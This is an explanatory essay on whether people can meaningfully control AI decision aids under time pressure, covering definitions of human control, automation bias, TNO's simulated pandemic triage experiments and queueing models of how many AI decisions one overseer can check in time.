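# Whether humans can meaningfully control AI systems that work with them under time and resource pressure

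## What it means to control an AI system under pressure

In an emergency unit during a pandemic, a doctor and an AI system may share the work of triage, which means deciding how urgently each patient needs care and whether to send them to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. Suppose one intensive-care bed is free and two patients need it, a fit woman of seventy and a man of fifty in poor health. The AI system recommends giving it to the man. While the doctor opens the two records, four more patients arrive. She has the authority to overrule the recommendation, but she may not have time to check whether it is sound.

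Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, simulated an emergency unit to study how much control a person keeps over a team that includes AI agents. They called this "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about weapons. Campaigners and governments feared machines that would select and attack targets with nobody answerable for the result, and the organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase as a demand that people stay in control of lethal force. Researchers have since applied it to medicine and road traffic, where a machine's decisions can also cause deaths.

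An agent is an AI system that can decide or act by itself on part of a task. It is semi-autonomous if people still decide some of the cases, set its limits or can stop it. The operator is the person who works with the agent during the task and whom the organisation expects to control it. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) describe control as a process of reaching one's goals despite disturbances that would otherwise prevent it. A driver who steers against a crosswind exercises control in this sense. An agent is harder to control than a car because it acts in the same task as the operator and changes the situation while the operator is still thinking.

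### Two accounts of control

A NATO research group wrote the definition of control that most directly fits work under pressure. As Boardman and McNeish report in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, the group says people have control when they can make "informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", whether to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they do not. Van der Waa and colleagues take "informed" to mean that the operator must understand both the situation and the system well enough to predict what the system will do and what will follow. "Sufficient time" can mean seconds or months, since a person who configures a system long before its use also influences it.

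An earlier NATO team divided control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree. The operator needs freedom to choose among courses of action, some means of changing the system's behaviour, and time to use it. The operator also needs to understand the situation, understand the system, and predict how the system will behave. The doctor with one bed left does well on the first two dimensions, since nothing stops her from choosing the woman and the software has an override button. But she is short of time, which also limits how well she can understand the situation and the system and predict what the system will do.

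The other influential account comes from philosophy. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) began with John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They counted the machine as part of that process and derived two necessary conditions for control, which they call tracking and tracing.

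Tracking requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts those reasons depend on. In a simple example of failure, an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies got every new picture right, but it was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking, and the test is what the system would do if the relevant facts or reasons were different. If a hospital decided that nurses who caught the virus at work should have priority, a triage agent that tracked the hospital's reasons would change how it allocated beds. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with control theory in engineering, which looks at the causal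 link between controller and machine. Under tracking, an operator can have her hand on the lever and still lack control if the machine's behaviour doesn't vary with her reasons.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what its effects may be. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. A drunk driver, for example, is in no state to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to a pilot whose collision-avoidance system swerves the aircraft in a split second. The pilot can override it, but much of his control comes from checking beforehand, or having others check, whether the system will let him do what he ought to do. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but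 think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do, nobody meets the condition, because no one person understands both. The condition can be used to assign blame, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend it to prevent harm.

The two accounts overlap but differ. Neither tracking nor tracing includes a time limit, and the reasons a system tracks may be those of a designer or legislator rather than the operator's. A system could therefore meet both conditions while its operator could do nothing to change its next decision. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control and is guilty for that reason. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that years of discussion have produced no shared definition. They also note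 that people can feel in control when they are not, so they measure that feeling separately from the team's compliance with guidelines and with the operator's own values. For work under pressure, it seems best to combine elements of both accounts and define meaningful human control as control in which a person can make informed choices in time to change what the system does, so that its behaviour responds to human reasons.

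### Time pressure and the two scarcities

"In time" can be made fairly exact. *Measurement of Workload*, an appendix to a report from the US National Academies, starts from a simple ratio:

time pressure = time required ÷ time available

If the doctor needs ninety seconds to compare two records and has sixty before the next decision is due, the ratio of time required to time available is 1.5. The appendix describes a ratio above 1 as cognitive overload and one far below 1 as underload. *Combining time and intensity effects assessing operator information processing load* applied the same ratio to simulated air traffic control, in a model where it determines both how loaded controllers feel and how well they perform. Estimates of the time required are always somewhat uncertain, because skilled people do several things at once and the times for separate tasks do not simply add up.

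A deadline puts people under pressure when it leaves little time for the work they have to do. At passport control, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, reported targets for handling one traveller run from 40 to 70 seconds, while people in experiments without a time limit take five or six seconds on average to judge whether two faces match. An officer who only had to compare faces would have ample time, but the same target could become tight if the officer also had to read documents and ask questions. Some psychologists also consider how the person feels. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* follows Ordóñez and Benson in saying that a time limit becomes time pressure only when it causes stress and a need to cope. The ratio of time needed to time available is more useful for design, because a hospital can estimate it before anyone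 is on shift, but the psychology explains how a high ratio affects decisions. Under severe pressure, people change their strategy, use fewer pieces of information and rely more on the negative ones, so they may still decide on time but be much less informed.

Beds are scarce in the emergency unit, as ambulances or ventilators might be elsewhere, and so is the doctor's attention. These shortages cause different problems. The shortage of beds makes the decision a moral one. If there were enough beds, the fit woman and the unhealthy man would both go to intensive care. With only one bed, guidelines may favour younger patients and also fitter ones. Van den Bosch and colleagues observe that the guidelines then give no clear answer for such a pair, and the physician has to fall back on personal moral values. The shortage of attention threatens control, and it would remain even if the hospital opened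 another ward, because somebody would still have to check each admission.

Each shortage can make the other worse. A lack of beds creates cases that the guidelines do not settle, and these take longer to think through, so doctors need more time per patient just when patients are arriving fastest. An agent can save the doctor's attention by sorting records or taking over routine cases, but it cannot add beds. If it gives a page of reasons with every recommendation, it may also use up the attention it was meant to save. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee warn that giving people more information does not always help, because too many options and too much information can overwhelm them.

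### When a person can intervene

People can control an AI agent before, during and after a task. Beforehand, a hospital can choose the agent, test it, train the staff and decide which patients it may assign by itself. During the task, the doctor can reject a recommendation or switch the agent off. Afterwards, the hospital can investigate why a patient went to the wrong ward and change the software or the rules. Boardman and McNeish describe a framework by Verdiesen and colleagues that divides control in each period into three layers: the technical system, the people and organisation around it, and its governance by law and policy. A review next week can protect later patients but can't help the man or the woman waiting now, and a rule written last month protects them only if its writers foresaw a case like theirs.

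Most public argument concerns the middle period and usually uses the metaphor of a loop. An operator in the loop must act before the machine does anything. One on the loop watches and can step in, and one out of the loop has no part in the action. These terms describe an operator's position but give very little indication of what the operator can do from there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an operator whose whole task is to press a button, as a reflex, when a light comes on. She is in the loop, but she has neither the information nor the options to steer the process.

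Diplomats have begun to use the term "nominal human control" for cases where, as Boardman and McNeish explain, an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, and that person has too little time, understanding or ability to affect the result. The gap between formal and usable control comes partly from the reasons organisations buy AI systems. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* notes that military operators would need a long time to form a complete picture of the situation, and that organisations deploy AI precisely because that time is lacking. Operators with enough time to check everything would often have enough time to do the work without AI.

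Operators may not check an AI system's output even when they have time. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into commission, where the clinician follows bad advice, and omission, where the clinician fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Errors of omission are harder for the clinician to notice because there is no suggestion to question. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, describes clinicians who take the absence of an alert as active reassurance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own, and a general preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts who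 will do so.

People's bias toward accepting an AI's suggestions can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers simulated the product and chose its error rate, so the figures do not carry over to a working clinic, but they do show that people with full authority to overrule an AI can often fail to use it. *MDEF-AI* describes this bias as strongest under time pressure and after a run of accurate advice.

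Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a task, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator needs this knowledge to resist an AI system's recommendations. The doctor has it if she knows that one bed is left, that the present choice is therefore final for one of the two patients, and that an ambulance with a third is ten minutes away. Without it, she may notice that a recommendation looks odd but have no grounds for overruling it. Her knowledge also goes out of date, so if she stops watching the queue for fifteen minutes because the agent is handling it, the queue will have changed when she looks again.

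### Three positions

Many researchers who build and test human-agent teams regard control as a design problem. On this view, the operator loses control because the work was divided badly, and a better division can restore it. Van der Waa and colleagues ask who decides what, when tasks change hands, and how the partners keep each other informed. They also want the agent to explain itself so that the operator can recognise its weak spots. A good team should also cope with surprises, because the person and the agent can take over each other's work. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who works on military AI at the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposes methods of analysis, design and evaluation for applying this principle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend design to the surroundings, suggesting separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Joanna Bryson, a professor of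 ethics and technology, defends the broader view in a book chapter for a NATO series, summarised in the Hertie School's *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary* (2026).

A more pessimistic view holds that human oversight mostly fails and gives false comfort. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that human supervision is not guaranteed to be effective when a system works far faster and on a far larger scale than any person. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, describes how automation bias can turn a clinician from an independent evaluator into a "procedural confirmer" of the machine's output. This decline may be self-reinforcing, and *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right? (2026)* warns that the person nominally in the loop may become less and less equipped to catch errors. Both medical papers still support supervision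 by clinicians, provided they have the knowledge, time and independence to do it, and European law already requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. Pessimists doubt that a busy ward will ever supply those conditions, and fear that a clinician's signature will convince everyone the output was checked when it wasn't.

Others would have people exercise control through the choices they make before the task starts. Boardman and McNeish list circumstances in which live supervision may be impossible: an enemy or the weather cuts communications, the system must respond too fast, there are too many systems for the available people, or the information is too complex to take in. Prior control may then be the only kind possible. In the debate on weapons, Roorda argued that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to deploy a weapon, even with no operator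 present at the attack. Asaro and others disagree, holding that a person must decide on each attack close to the moment it begins. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, since a person can control an outcome from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge beforehand how the weapon will behave around civilians, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could shut it down at once. Prior control still demands human attention, though earlier and perhaps in calmer conditions, and people must foresee the cases that the operator would otherwise have met one at a time.

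## Three ways of sharing a triage task, tested in a simulated pandemic

Experiments can test part of the dispute about prior control by giving people the same task with and without a say in the decisions as they happen. In TNO's simulated emergency unit, which allows this comparison, one person plays the doctor, and an AI agent advises her, shares the patients with her, or handles all of them under instructions she gave beforehand. TNO ran two experiments in the unit during the Covid-19 pandemic. In November 2020 van der Waa and colleagues interviewed health professionals who had tried these arrangements. In February 2021 Van den Bosch and colleagues measured what laypeople did in them, publishing the results in 2025.

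### The simulated emergency unit

Each round brings 16 fictitious patients infected with the virus. The doctor sends each one to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. In the later study the unit had three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, and more patients with severe symptoms arrived than intensive care could take. The researchers told participants to expect between 12 and 20 patients, arriving at an irregular pace.

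Patients receive no care while they wait, so their condition worsens, and a seriously ill patient may die before the doctor reaches a decision. The longer the doctor thinks about one patient, the worse the others become. The doctor can open the patients' cards in any order. Each card lists the severity of the symptoms, general fitness, age, gender, profession and family situation. In the later study, the cards also included an artificial portrait and a short life story to make the choices feel less abstract. A simple model then calculates how each patient fares, though Van den Bosch and colleagues don't claim that it is medically valid.

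The participants worked with a simplified version of real Dutch guidelines for "code black", the stage at which hospitals can no longer give everyone normal care. Dutch hospitals never reached that stage, but in February 2021 many people feared they would, and the public was hotly debating the guidelines. Under these guidelines, doctors should try to do good for as many people as possible rather than think only of the patient in front of them. Where the guidelines were unclear, participants were free to follow their own values. The health professionals in the first study found the task and its pressures fairly realistic, rating each about 76 out of 100.

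### Who decides in each arrangement

In the advice arrangement, the agent gives information and advice, and the person makes every decision. When the doctor opens a patient's card, she sees a recommendation and statistics about similar patients, such as the chance of survival with each kind of care. If she goes against the recommendation, the agent can explain why it recommended the other option. She still has to assign every patient herself, and she has the agent's advice to read as well.

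In the divided arrangement, the doctor and the agent each decide some of the cases. Before the round, the doctor fills in a questionnaire about which patients should have priority when beds are scarce, and the researchers build her answers into the agent. As patients arrive, the agent decides the cases it can settle and passes the hard ones to her, which is called escalation. In the first study, she could also change the split by taking a patient back from the agent or handing one over. The two then work at the same time and draw on the same beds.

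In the pre-instructed arrangement, the doctor instructs the agent beforehand, again by answering the questionnaire, and the agent then decides every case. She watches and may ask for explanations, but she cannot change a decision. If she dislikes what she sees, she can only revise her answers before the next round. Van der Waa and colleagues intended this design for tasks in which people are too slow or communication is too poor for anyone to step in.

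### How the agent scores a patient

The agent of the first study followed a short rule, which makes it possible to see exactly what the doctor's instructions did. A patient starts with 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. The questionnaire then asks about four personal factors: age, profession, gender and family situation. For each, the doctor may choose "no priority" or say which group should come first. A patient in the favoured group gains 0.25 and anyone outside it loses 0.25:

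score = severity + 0.25 × (favourable factors − unfavourable factors)

A score of at least 2.5 means intensive care, a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 means the ward, and anything lower means home.

Suppose the doctor gives priority to patients under 60, to people in medical professions and to parents, and chooses "no priority" for gender. The fit woman of seventy from the opening example arrives with severe symptoms. If she has no children and never worked in medicine, three factors count against her:

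3 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 2.25

She misses the threshold of 2.5 and goes to the ward, even if an intensive-care bed is free. If the doctor had also favoured women, she would have scored 2.5 and gone to intensive care. The man of fifty, also severely ill, scores 3.25 if he has children and works outside medicine. His poor health doesn't affect his score because the rule doesn't include fitness.

The doctor chose which groups to favour, but the researchers chose the size of each adjustment and the thresholds. With their numbers, a patient with average symptoms, two favourable factors and two neutral ones scores 2.5 and gets intensive care, while the severely ill woman goes to the ward. A doctor could easily agree with each of her answers and still object to that result. The questionnaire didn't let her say how much a factor should weigh against medical need.

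The rule also determined which cases reached her in the divided arrangement, where the agent escalated a case if two patients had the same score and only one bed was available. The woman and the man have different scores, so the agent would not escalate the choice between them, even though the arrangement was meant to leave such dilemmas to a person. In the pre-instructed arrangement, the agent broke exact ties by giving the bed to whichever patient came first.

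In the later study, Van den Bosch and colleagues changed the rule by adding fitness as a fifth factor, averaging the five into an adjustment between −1 and +1, and raising the threshold for intensive care to 3. A severely ill patient with a negative adjustment therefore no longer qualifies for intensive care. With the same instructions as before, the woman scores 2.6 and the man about 2.9, so a pre-instructed agent would send both to the ward and leave the bed empty. In the divided arrangement, the agent escalated patients to the doctor if their scores were within 0.5 of each other, so it would have escalated both. Under this rule, escalation could let the doctor correct the results of a poor formula as well as decide moral dilemmas.

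### What seven health professionals experienced

Each professional in the first study spent about two hours with an experimenter, thinking aloud during the task and answering questions after each round. Four had triage experience as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. They all did the task first alone, then with advice, then with divided work and finally with the pre-instructed agent, so practice and tiredness could account for some of the differences they described. One missed the divided round because of a technical fault.

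When the agent gave advice, the professionals felt strongly responsible for the patients and in adequate control of the decisions. They took the agent's agreement with their first opinion as confirmation, and many took disagreement as a reason to change their minds. Van der Waa and colleagues had drawn the advice from ten people with no medical expertise, who had assigned care as if beds were unlimited. The professionals assumed that it reflected what doctors generally decide, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". They made the final decision on every patient, but some of them deferred to people who knew less than they did. By the definition of control used here, their choices were timely but poorly informed.

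Seven interviews cannot show how far advice moves decisions in general. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 physicians estimated from medical records whether 59 critically ill patients would survive, and then saw a probability calculated by an AI system. According to the Viennese life-science platform LISAvienna, the advice shifted their estimates of mortality by about 30 percent on average. Such a shift is welcome if the system is right, but it suggests that experienced doctors, too, give considerable weight to a computed figure.

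The TNO agent offered three kinds of explanation: how confident it was, which features had counted most, and why it had picked one option over another. The professionals hardly used them. One said of the advice round, "All that text took too much time to read". In the divided round, two people left patients with the agent without reviewing its reasons because the review took too long. The problem got worse with the pre-instructed agent, which kept making decisions while they read. Another professional complained, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients".

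Afterwards, all the participants called the explanations useful. During the task, they most often opened one because the agent had disagreed with them. The explanations were meant to correct misplaced trust, but mainly people who already had doubts read them. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that automation bias contributed as well as haste, because people who rely on the agent see no need to check its reasons. They suggest studying when and how an agent presents an explanation at least as closely as what it contains.

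The professionals liked that dividing the patients made the work faster, and one deliberately left patients with the agent so that they would receive care sooner. But most struggled to keep an overview. When the agent gave someone the last intensive-care bed, it changed what the doctor could do for her own patients, so she felt she had to watch the agent's cases too. Three said outright that watching both sets of patients was too much for them to keep adequate control. Two others didn't feel this strain because they trusted the agent to follow their values and stopped worrying about its patients. Dividing the work left the doctor with fewer decisions, but it saved her attention only if she was willing to stop monitoring the agent's patients.

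All seven professionals disliked the pre-instructed arrangement, and six liked it least of the three. The seventh preferred it, but only if the doctor could overrule the agent. The professionals did not feel responsible for the agent's decisions, and some saw little reason to supervise it. Their biggest concern was that they could not overrule it. Some agreed that the agent had followed their questionnaire answers but still did not feel in control.

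Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel more in control when they quickly notice the consequences of their actions. Taking a patient back from the agent has an immediate effect, whereas an answer to the questionnaire shows its effect only once the agent is at work. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the delay separately. The delayed form of control was also weaker, since people could express a few preferences but could not intervene afterwards. The professionals also never got to revise their answers. The agent used the same ones in the last round as in the round before, so nobody tried the cycle of watching, correcting and watching again that was supposed to make the arrangement work.

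The interviews are better evidence of why people preferred an arrangement than of how many preferred it. The paper's counts do not always agree. In one place three of the seven prefer the advice arrangement, in another all seven do, and in a third five rank it first. Four also liked the idea of combining it with the divided arrangement once the agent was "more mature".

### Subjective, normative and moral control

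TNO's researchers divide control into three measurable components. Subjective control is the control people experience. Normative control is the ability to make the team comply with rules set by an outside authority, such as medical guidelines. Moral control is the ability to make the team act according to the operator's own moral values. A doctor can have one without another, for instance when following the guidelines leads to a result she finds morally wrong.

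Van den Bosch and colleagues measured subjective control by asking participants after each round to rate four statements about whether they had kept an overview, whether they had felt time pressure, whether their decisions had been appropriate at the time, and whether care had been well distributed. The researchers also showed participants four of their patients again and asked how content they were with the decisions.

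To measure normative control, the researchers showed all 64 patient cards to an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience, who judged which of the three destinations complied with the guidelines for each patient. They then calculated the share of the team's decisions that matched the nurse's judgements.

To measure moral control, the researchers asked participants whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a bed, and in which direction. They scored each decision +1 if it agreed with these values, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it was unrelated. For a participant who favoured married people, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, to the ward 0 and home −1.

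### What 21 laypeople did

The participants in the second experiment were 11 women and 10 men, 27 years old on average, all with higher education and none with a medical background. They worked under the three arrangements in random order, which removes one weakness of the earlier study. But like the professionals, they all did a round alone first, so any improvement over that round could be due to practice.

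Overall, 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines. Compliance was highest in the divided arrangement, followed by the advice arrangement. The pre-instructed agent did significantly worse than both, and no better than people working alone.

| Measure | Person alone | Advice | Divided | Pre-instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with guidelines | lowest | second highest | highest | not clearly different from alone |
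| Self-rated control | similar | similar | similar | similar |
| Agreement with own values (−1 to +1) | −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| Moral load | higher | higher | higher | lowest |

Participants' ratings of their control and their contentment with the decisions did not differ significantly across the four rounds. With so few people, the test could have missed a real difference. The questions may also have been unsuited to detecting one, since none of the four statements asks whether the person could influence the agent. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that someone with little or no control could still agree that care was well distributed. This may be why the professionals, whom the interviewers asked directly about control, described a sharp difference between the arrangements that did not appear in the laypeople's ratings.

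The researchers measured moral load, the effort of weighing moral principles, with statements such as "I felt uncomfortable with some of my choices". It was lightest in the round where the agent made all the decisions. Participants also liked that round least and found it the least believable, and several told the experiment leader that they felt less involved. The lighter load may not be a benefit, because feeling responsible for the patients also counted towards it. A low score may therefore mean that people cared less about decisions they could not change.

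More simulated patients survived in the advice and divided arrangements than in the other two rounds. These two arrangements also differed significantly from each other, and the test results suggest that more patients survived in the advice arrangement. If so, the arrangement that followed the guidelines most closely did not have the most survivors. The health model was separate from the guidelines, so better compliance would not necessarily save more simulated patients.

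### How much the results say about control

Van den Bosch and colleagues claim more in their abstract than their results support. They write that people who received advice or shared the patients "were able to exercise more control", but only compliance with the guidelines differed significantly between the rounds. The two measures of subjective control and the moral measure did not. The researchers may simply mean that these participants had more opportunity to intervene, which is true, but they built that into the experiment's design. The abstract also mentions greater engagement, based on how much people liked the task and on remarks they made to the experiment leader. Its statements about moral load and believability do match the results.

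The 54% compliance score is also an imperfect measure of human control. The nurse judged each patient separately, without considering how many beds were free. If she judged that five severely ill patients belonged in intensive care and only three could go there, the team had to break the guidelines at least twice, however well the doctor controlled the agent. Participants could also break a guideline for a good reason. For example, a severely ill but fairly fit patient might survive on the ward, which would save an intensive-care bed for somebody worse off. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe participants who planned ahead like this, but later concede that their design cannot establish whether people used the strategy or whether it worked. If participants did use it, some of the decisions that lowered the score showed strong human control.

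Conversely, a doctor who accepts every recommendation unread will score well on compliance if the agent is good, even though she has controlled nothing. Van den Bosch and colleagues therefore call compliance a weak measure, although they think steady compliance over many cases is usually a sign of control. Experts interviewed for *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* likewise warned that good outcomes can occur without control and bad outcomes with it. A better test would be to give the agent a fault and see whether the team still makes sound decisions.

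Asking people how much control they feel they have does not solve this problem. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a driving experiment in which researchers made the automation fail and measured how fast drivers reacted. Drivers who reacted more slowly gave higher ratings for having sufficient control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The correlation was modest, and it may not hold for triage.

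The moral measure seems to have failed. Scores were close to zero in every round, even with the pre-instructed agent, which had the participant's values built into its formula. A working measure of agreement with those values should have given this agent a score above zero, but it scored −0.14. The shortage of beds may partly explain this. With three intensive-care beds for 16 patients, the doctor had few chances to give favoured patients the destination that counted as agreement, and she had to send many people home whatever she thought of them.

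Van den Bosch and colleagues blame the questionnaire. It asked people in the abstract whether marital status or age should count, and the researchers now doubt that such questions make people think hard about their values. They also consider the possibility that participants had no moral views on these characteristics, but other research makes that less likely. Gradwohl, Neth and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit discrimination and ingroup favoritism, but no implicit biases*, presented hypothetical triage decisions to 2,296 laypeople and found open discrimination and favouritism towards people's own groups. TNO's method may have been too crude to capture any such preferences its participants had. If so, the pre-instructed agent also had poor instructions, because its formula used the same answers.

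This weakens the broader conclusion that control before the task adds little to meaningful human control. Participants could only answer a few questions about personal characteristics. They could not set the weights or try the agent out and correct it. Hospitals or armed forces that set limits in advance would normally do more. The agent's formula could also lower compliance by keeping severely ill patients out of intensive care. The divided arrangement used the same kind of agent and had the best compliance, which suggests that people corrected some of its mistakes or that escalation kept the worst cases away from it. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

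The comparison also has a flaw. Van den Bosch and colleagues prepared four series of patients and used a different one for each round, the same for all participants. They describe the series as similar, but if the one used in the divided arrangement had more patients with an obvious destination, compliance would have risen there for reasons unrelated to the agent. Rotating the series among the arrangements would have ruled this out.

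Neither study shows how time pressure affects control, because patients arrived quickly under every arrangement. Only experiments that vary the deadline can show how much control is lost when there is less time. Several professionals reported severe pressure, while the laypeople said they had not felt much. This may be partly because the professionals had to think aloud as they worked, and partly because they knew what a delay could mean for a real patient. The TNO studies compare ways of dividing the work in a busy unit, and their most consistent finding is that people want to be able to change the agent's decisions while it is making them.

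### When the advice is biased

The professionals felt most in control when the agent only advised them. A related experiment tested whether people in that position would correct an agent that was systematically wrong. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (Van der Stigchel, 2021), a master's thesis at Radboud University with two TNO researchers among its advisers, had participants do pandemic triage with an agent that supplied data and recommendations but no explanations. Some participants received sound advice and others biased advice, and the participants made all the decisions.

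The participants could have rejected any recommendation, but they did not correct the agent's bias, and it carried over into the team's decisions. *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, says more cautiously that people "may not be sufficiently in control" to neutralise an agent's bias. The researchers call the work exploratory, so it gives no reliable estimate of how often this happens. But it comes closer to testing control than a compliance score does, because it gave people something to correct. It also casts doubt on the common proposal to deal with biased systems by keeping a person in the loop.

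A bias is harder to notice than a single absurd recommendation, because each decision may look defensible and the pattern appears only when someone compares many patients. A doctor with a queue has little time to do that, so a larger set of cases would help an auditor afterwards more than it would help her.

The form of the advice may matter. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which people read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion. Without advice, the participants showed no bias. When they received a biased algorithm's recommendations on what to do, both clinicians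 and non-experts called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men.

*Just Following AI Orders* also tested a version in which the algorithm attached a descriptive flag to a case instead of recommending an action. People who saw only the flags kept to their original, unbiased decisions. The TNO professionals valued the survival statistics more than the agent's other explanations, and several missed them when they moved on to the divided arrangement. An agent that supplies facts and leaves the conclusion to the doctor may preserve more of her judgement, but reaching that conclusion takes time she may not have.

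## How many decisions one person can check in the time available

Whether a doctor has time to reach her own conclusion about a patient depends partly on how many other patients are waiting for her. Suppose the agent in the emergency unit proposes where to send each patient and waits for her to confirm before acting. Each check is easy and takes her two minutes on average. Engineers who plan call centres would model her as a server with a queue and could calculate how many checks she can take on before her approvals start to come too late.

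### Why waiting grows so fast

The arrival rate is the number of decisions that reach the doctor in an hour, and the checking time is how long she needs for one. Multiplying them gives her utilisation, the share of her time that these decisions take up:

utilisation = arrival rate × checking time

At 25 decisions an hour and two minutes each, she is busy for 50 minutes of every hour, so her utilisation is about 83%. Utilisation is the same ratio of time required to time available, but averaged over a long period instead of applied to one decision. If it exceeds 100%, the backlog grows for as long as patients keep arriving at that rate. Patients can still have to wait when it is below 100%, because she can't use her spare minutes to check decisions that haven't arrived yet. If nobody arrives for a quarter of an hour and then four patients arrive together, the last has to wait while she deals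 with the other three.

In the simplest standard model, patients arrive at random and checking times vary at random. The average wait before she starts on a case is then

mean wait = checking time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

The last term is the share of her time that is free, so the wait grows without limit as utilisation approaches 1. Going from 25 to 28 decisions an hour cuts her free time from 10 minutes an hour to 4 and raises the mean wait from 10 minutes to 28. The share of cases that wait longer than a time t, shown in the last column below, is utilisation × e^(−(1 − utilisation) × t ÷ checking time).

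| Decisions per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Share waiting more than 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes | 14% |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes | 29% |
| 25 | 83% | 10 minutes | 55% |
| 28 | 93% | 28 minutes | 79% |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes | 89% |

Going from 15 to 20 decisions an hour adds two minutes to the average wait, while going from 25 to 28 adds eighteen. If patients come to harm after waiting five minutes, then at 25 decisions an hour the doctor is too late for more than half of them, even though she understands every case, has the authority to change every decision and still has some free time.

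*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, applies the same theory to escalation. It counts human oversight as ineffective when the expected wait is longer than the time people have to undo the action. This test is lenient because it uses an average. At 20 decisions an hour, the mean wait of four minutes is within a five-minute limit, yet 29% of cases wait longer than five minutes. The framework also requires the system to treat an action as refused if no operator can reach it in time. That default is sensible for a bank transfer, but it would harm a patient who gets worse without treatment.

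The calculation assumes that patients arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that most checks are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that the doctor works alone, takes cases in order of arrival, skips none, and keeps the same speed and quality however long the queue gets. The results are long-run averages, and at 28 an hour a queue that starts empty would need much more than one shift to reach them.

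Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic. If every check took exactly two minutes, the mean waits would halve, and a doctor who sees the most urgent patients first can protect them by making the others wait longer. Other assumptions are too optimistic, because real arrivals come in bursts and people do not work equally well all day. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models congestion in escalation, also treats human work as perfect and constant, and it names fatigue under a backlog as the obvious thing to add. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes reviewers who tire and finds that safety is highest when the system escalates only some of its actions, so it matters which ones it chooses.

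*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that can arise when many AI agents interact. The table suggests this could happen abruptly. A supervisor at 83% utilisation may feel busy but able to cope, yet increasing the workload by an eighth nearly triples the wait.

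### How many machines one person can supervise

Research on robots approaches the problem through the number of machines. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at once. It depends on how long a robot can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, which they called neglect time, and on how long the person needs to put it right. The simple formula is

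fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If a machine can safely run for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, it takes up 2 minutes in every 12, and one person can supervise six. But six machines at 2 minutes each fill all 12 minutes, so the formula puts the operator's utilisation at exactly 1. It holds only if the machines need her strictly in turn. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time a machine spends waiting for the operator:

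fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 3 minutes of waiting, the answer drops from six machines to three, since 10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 3.

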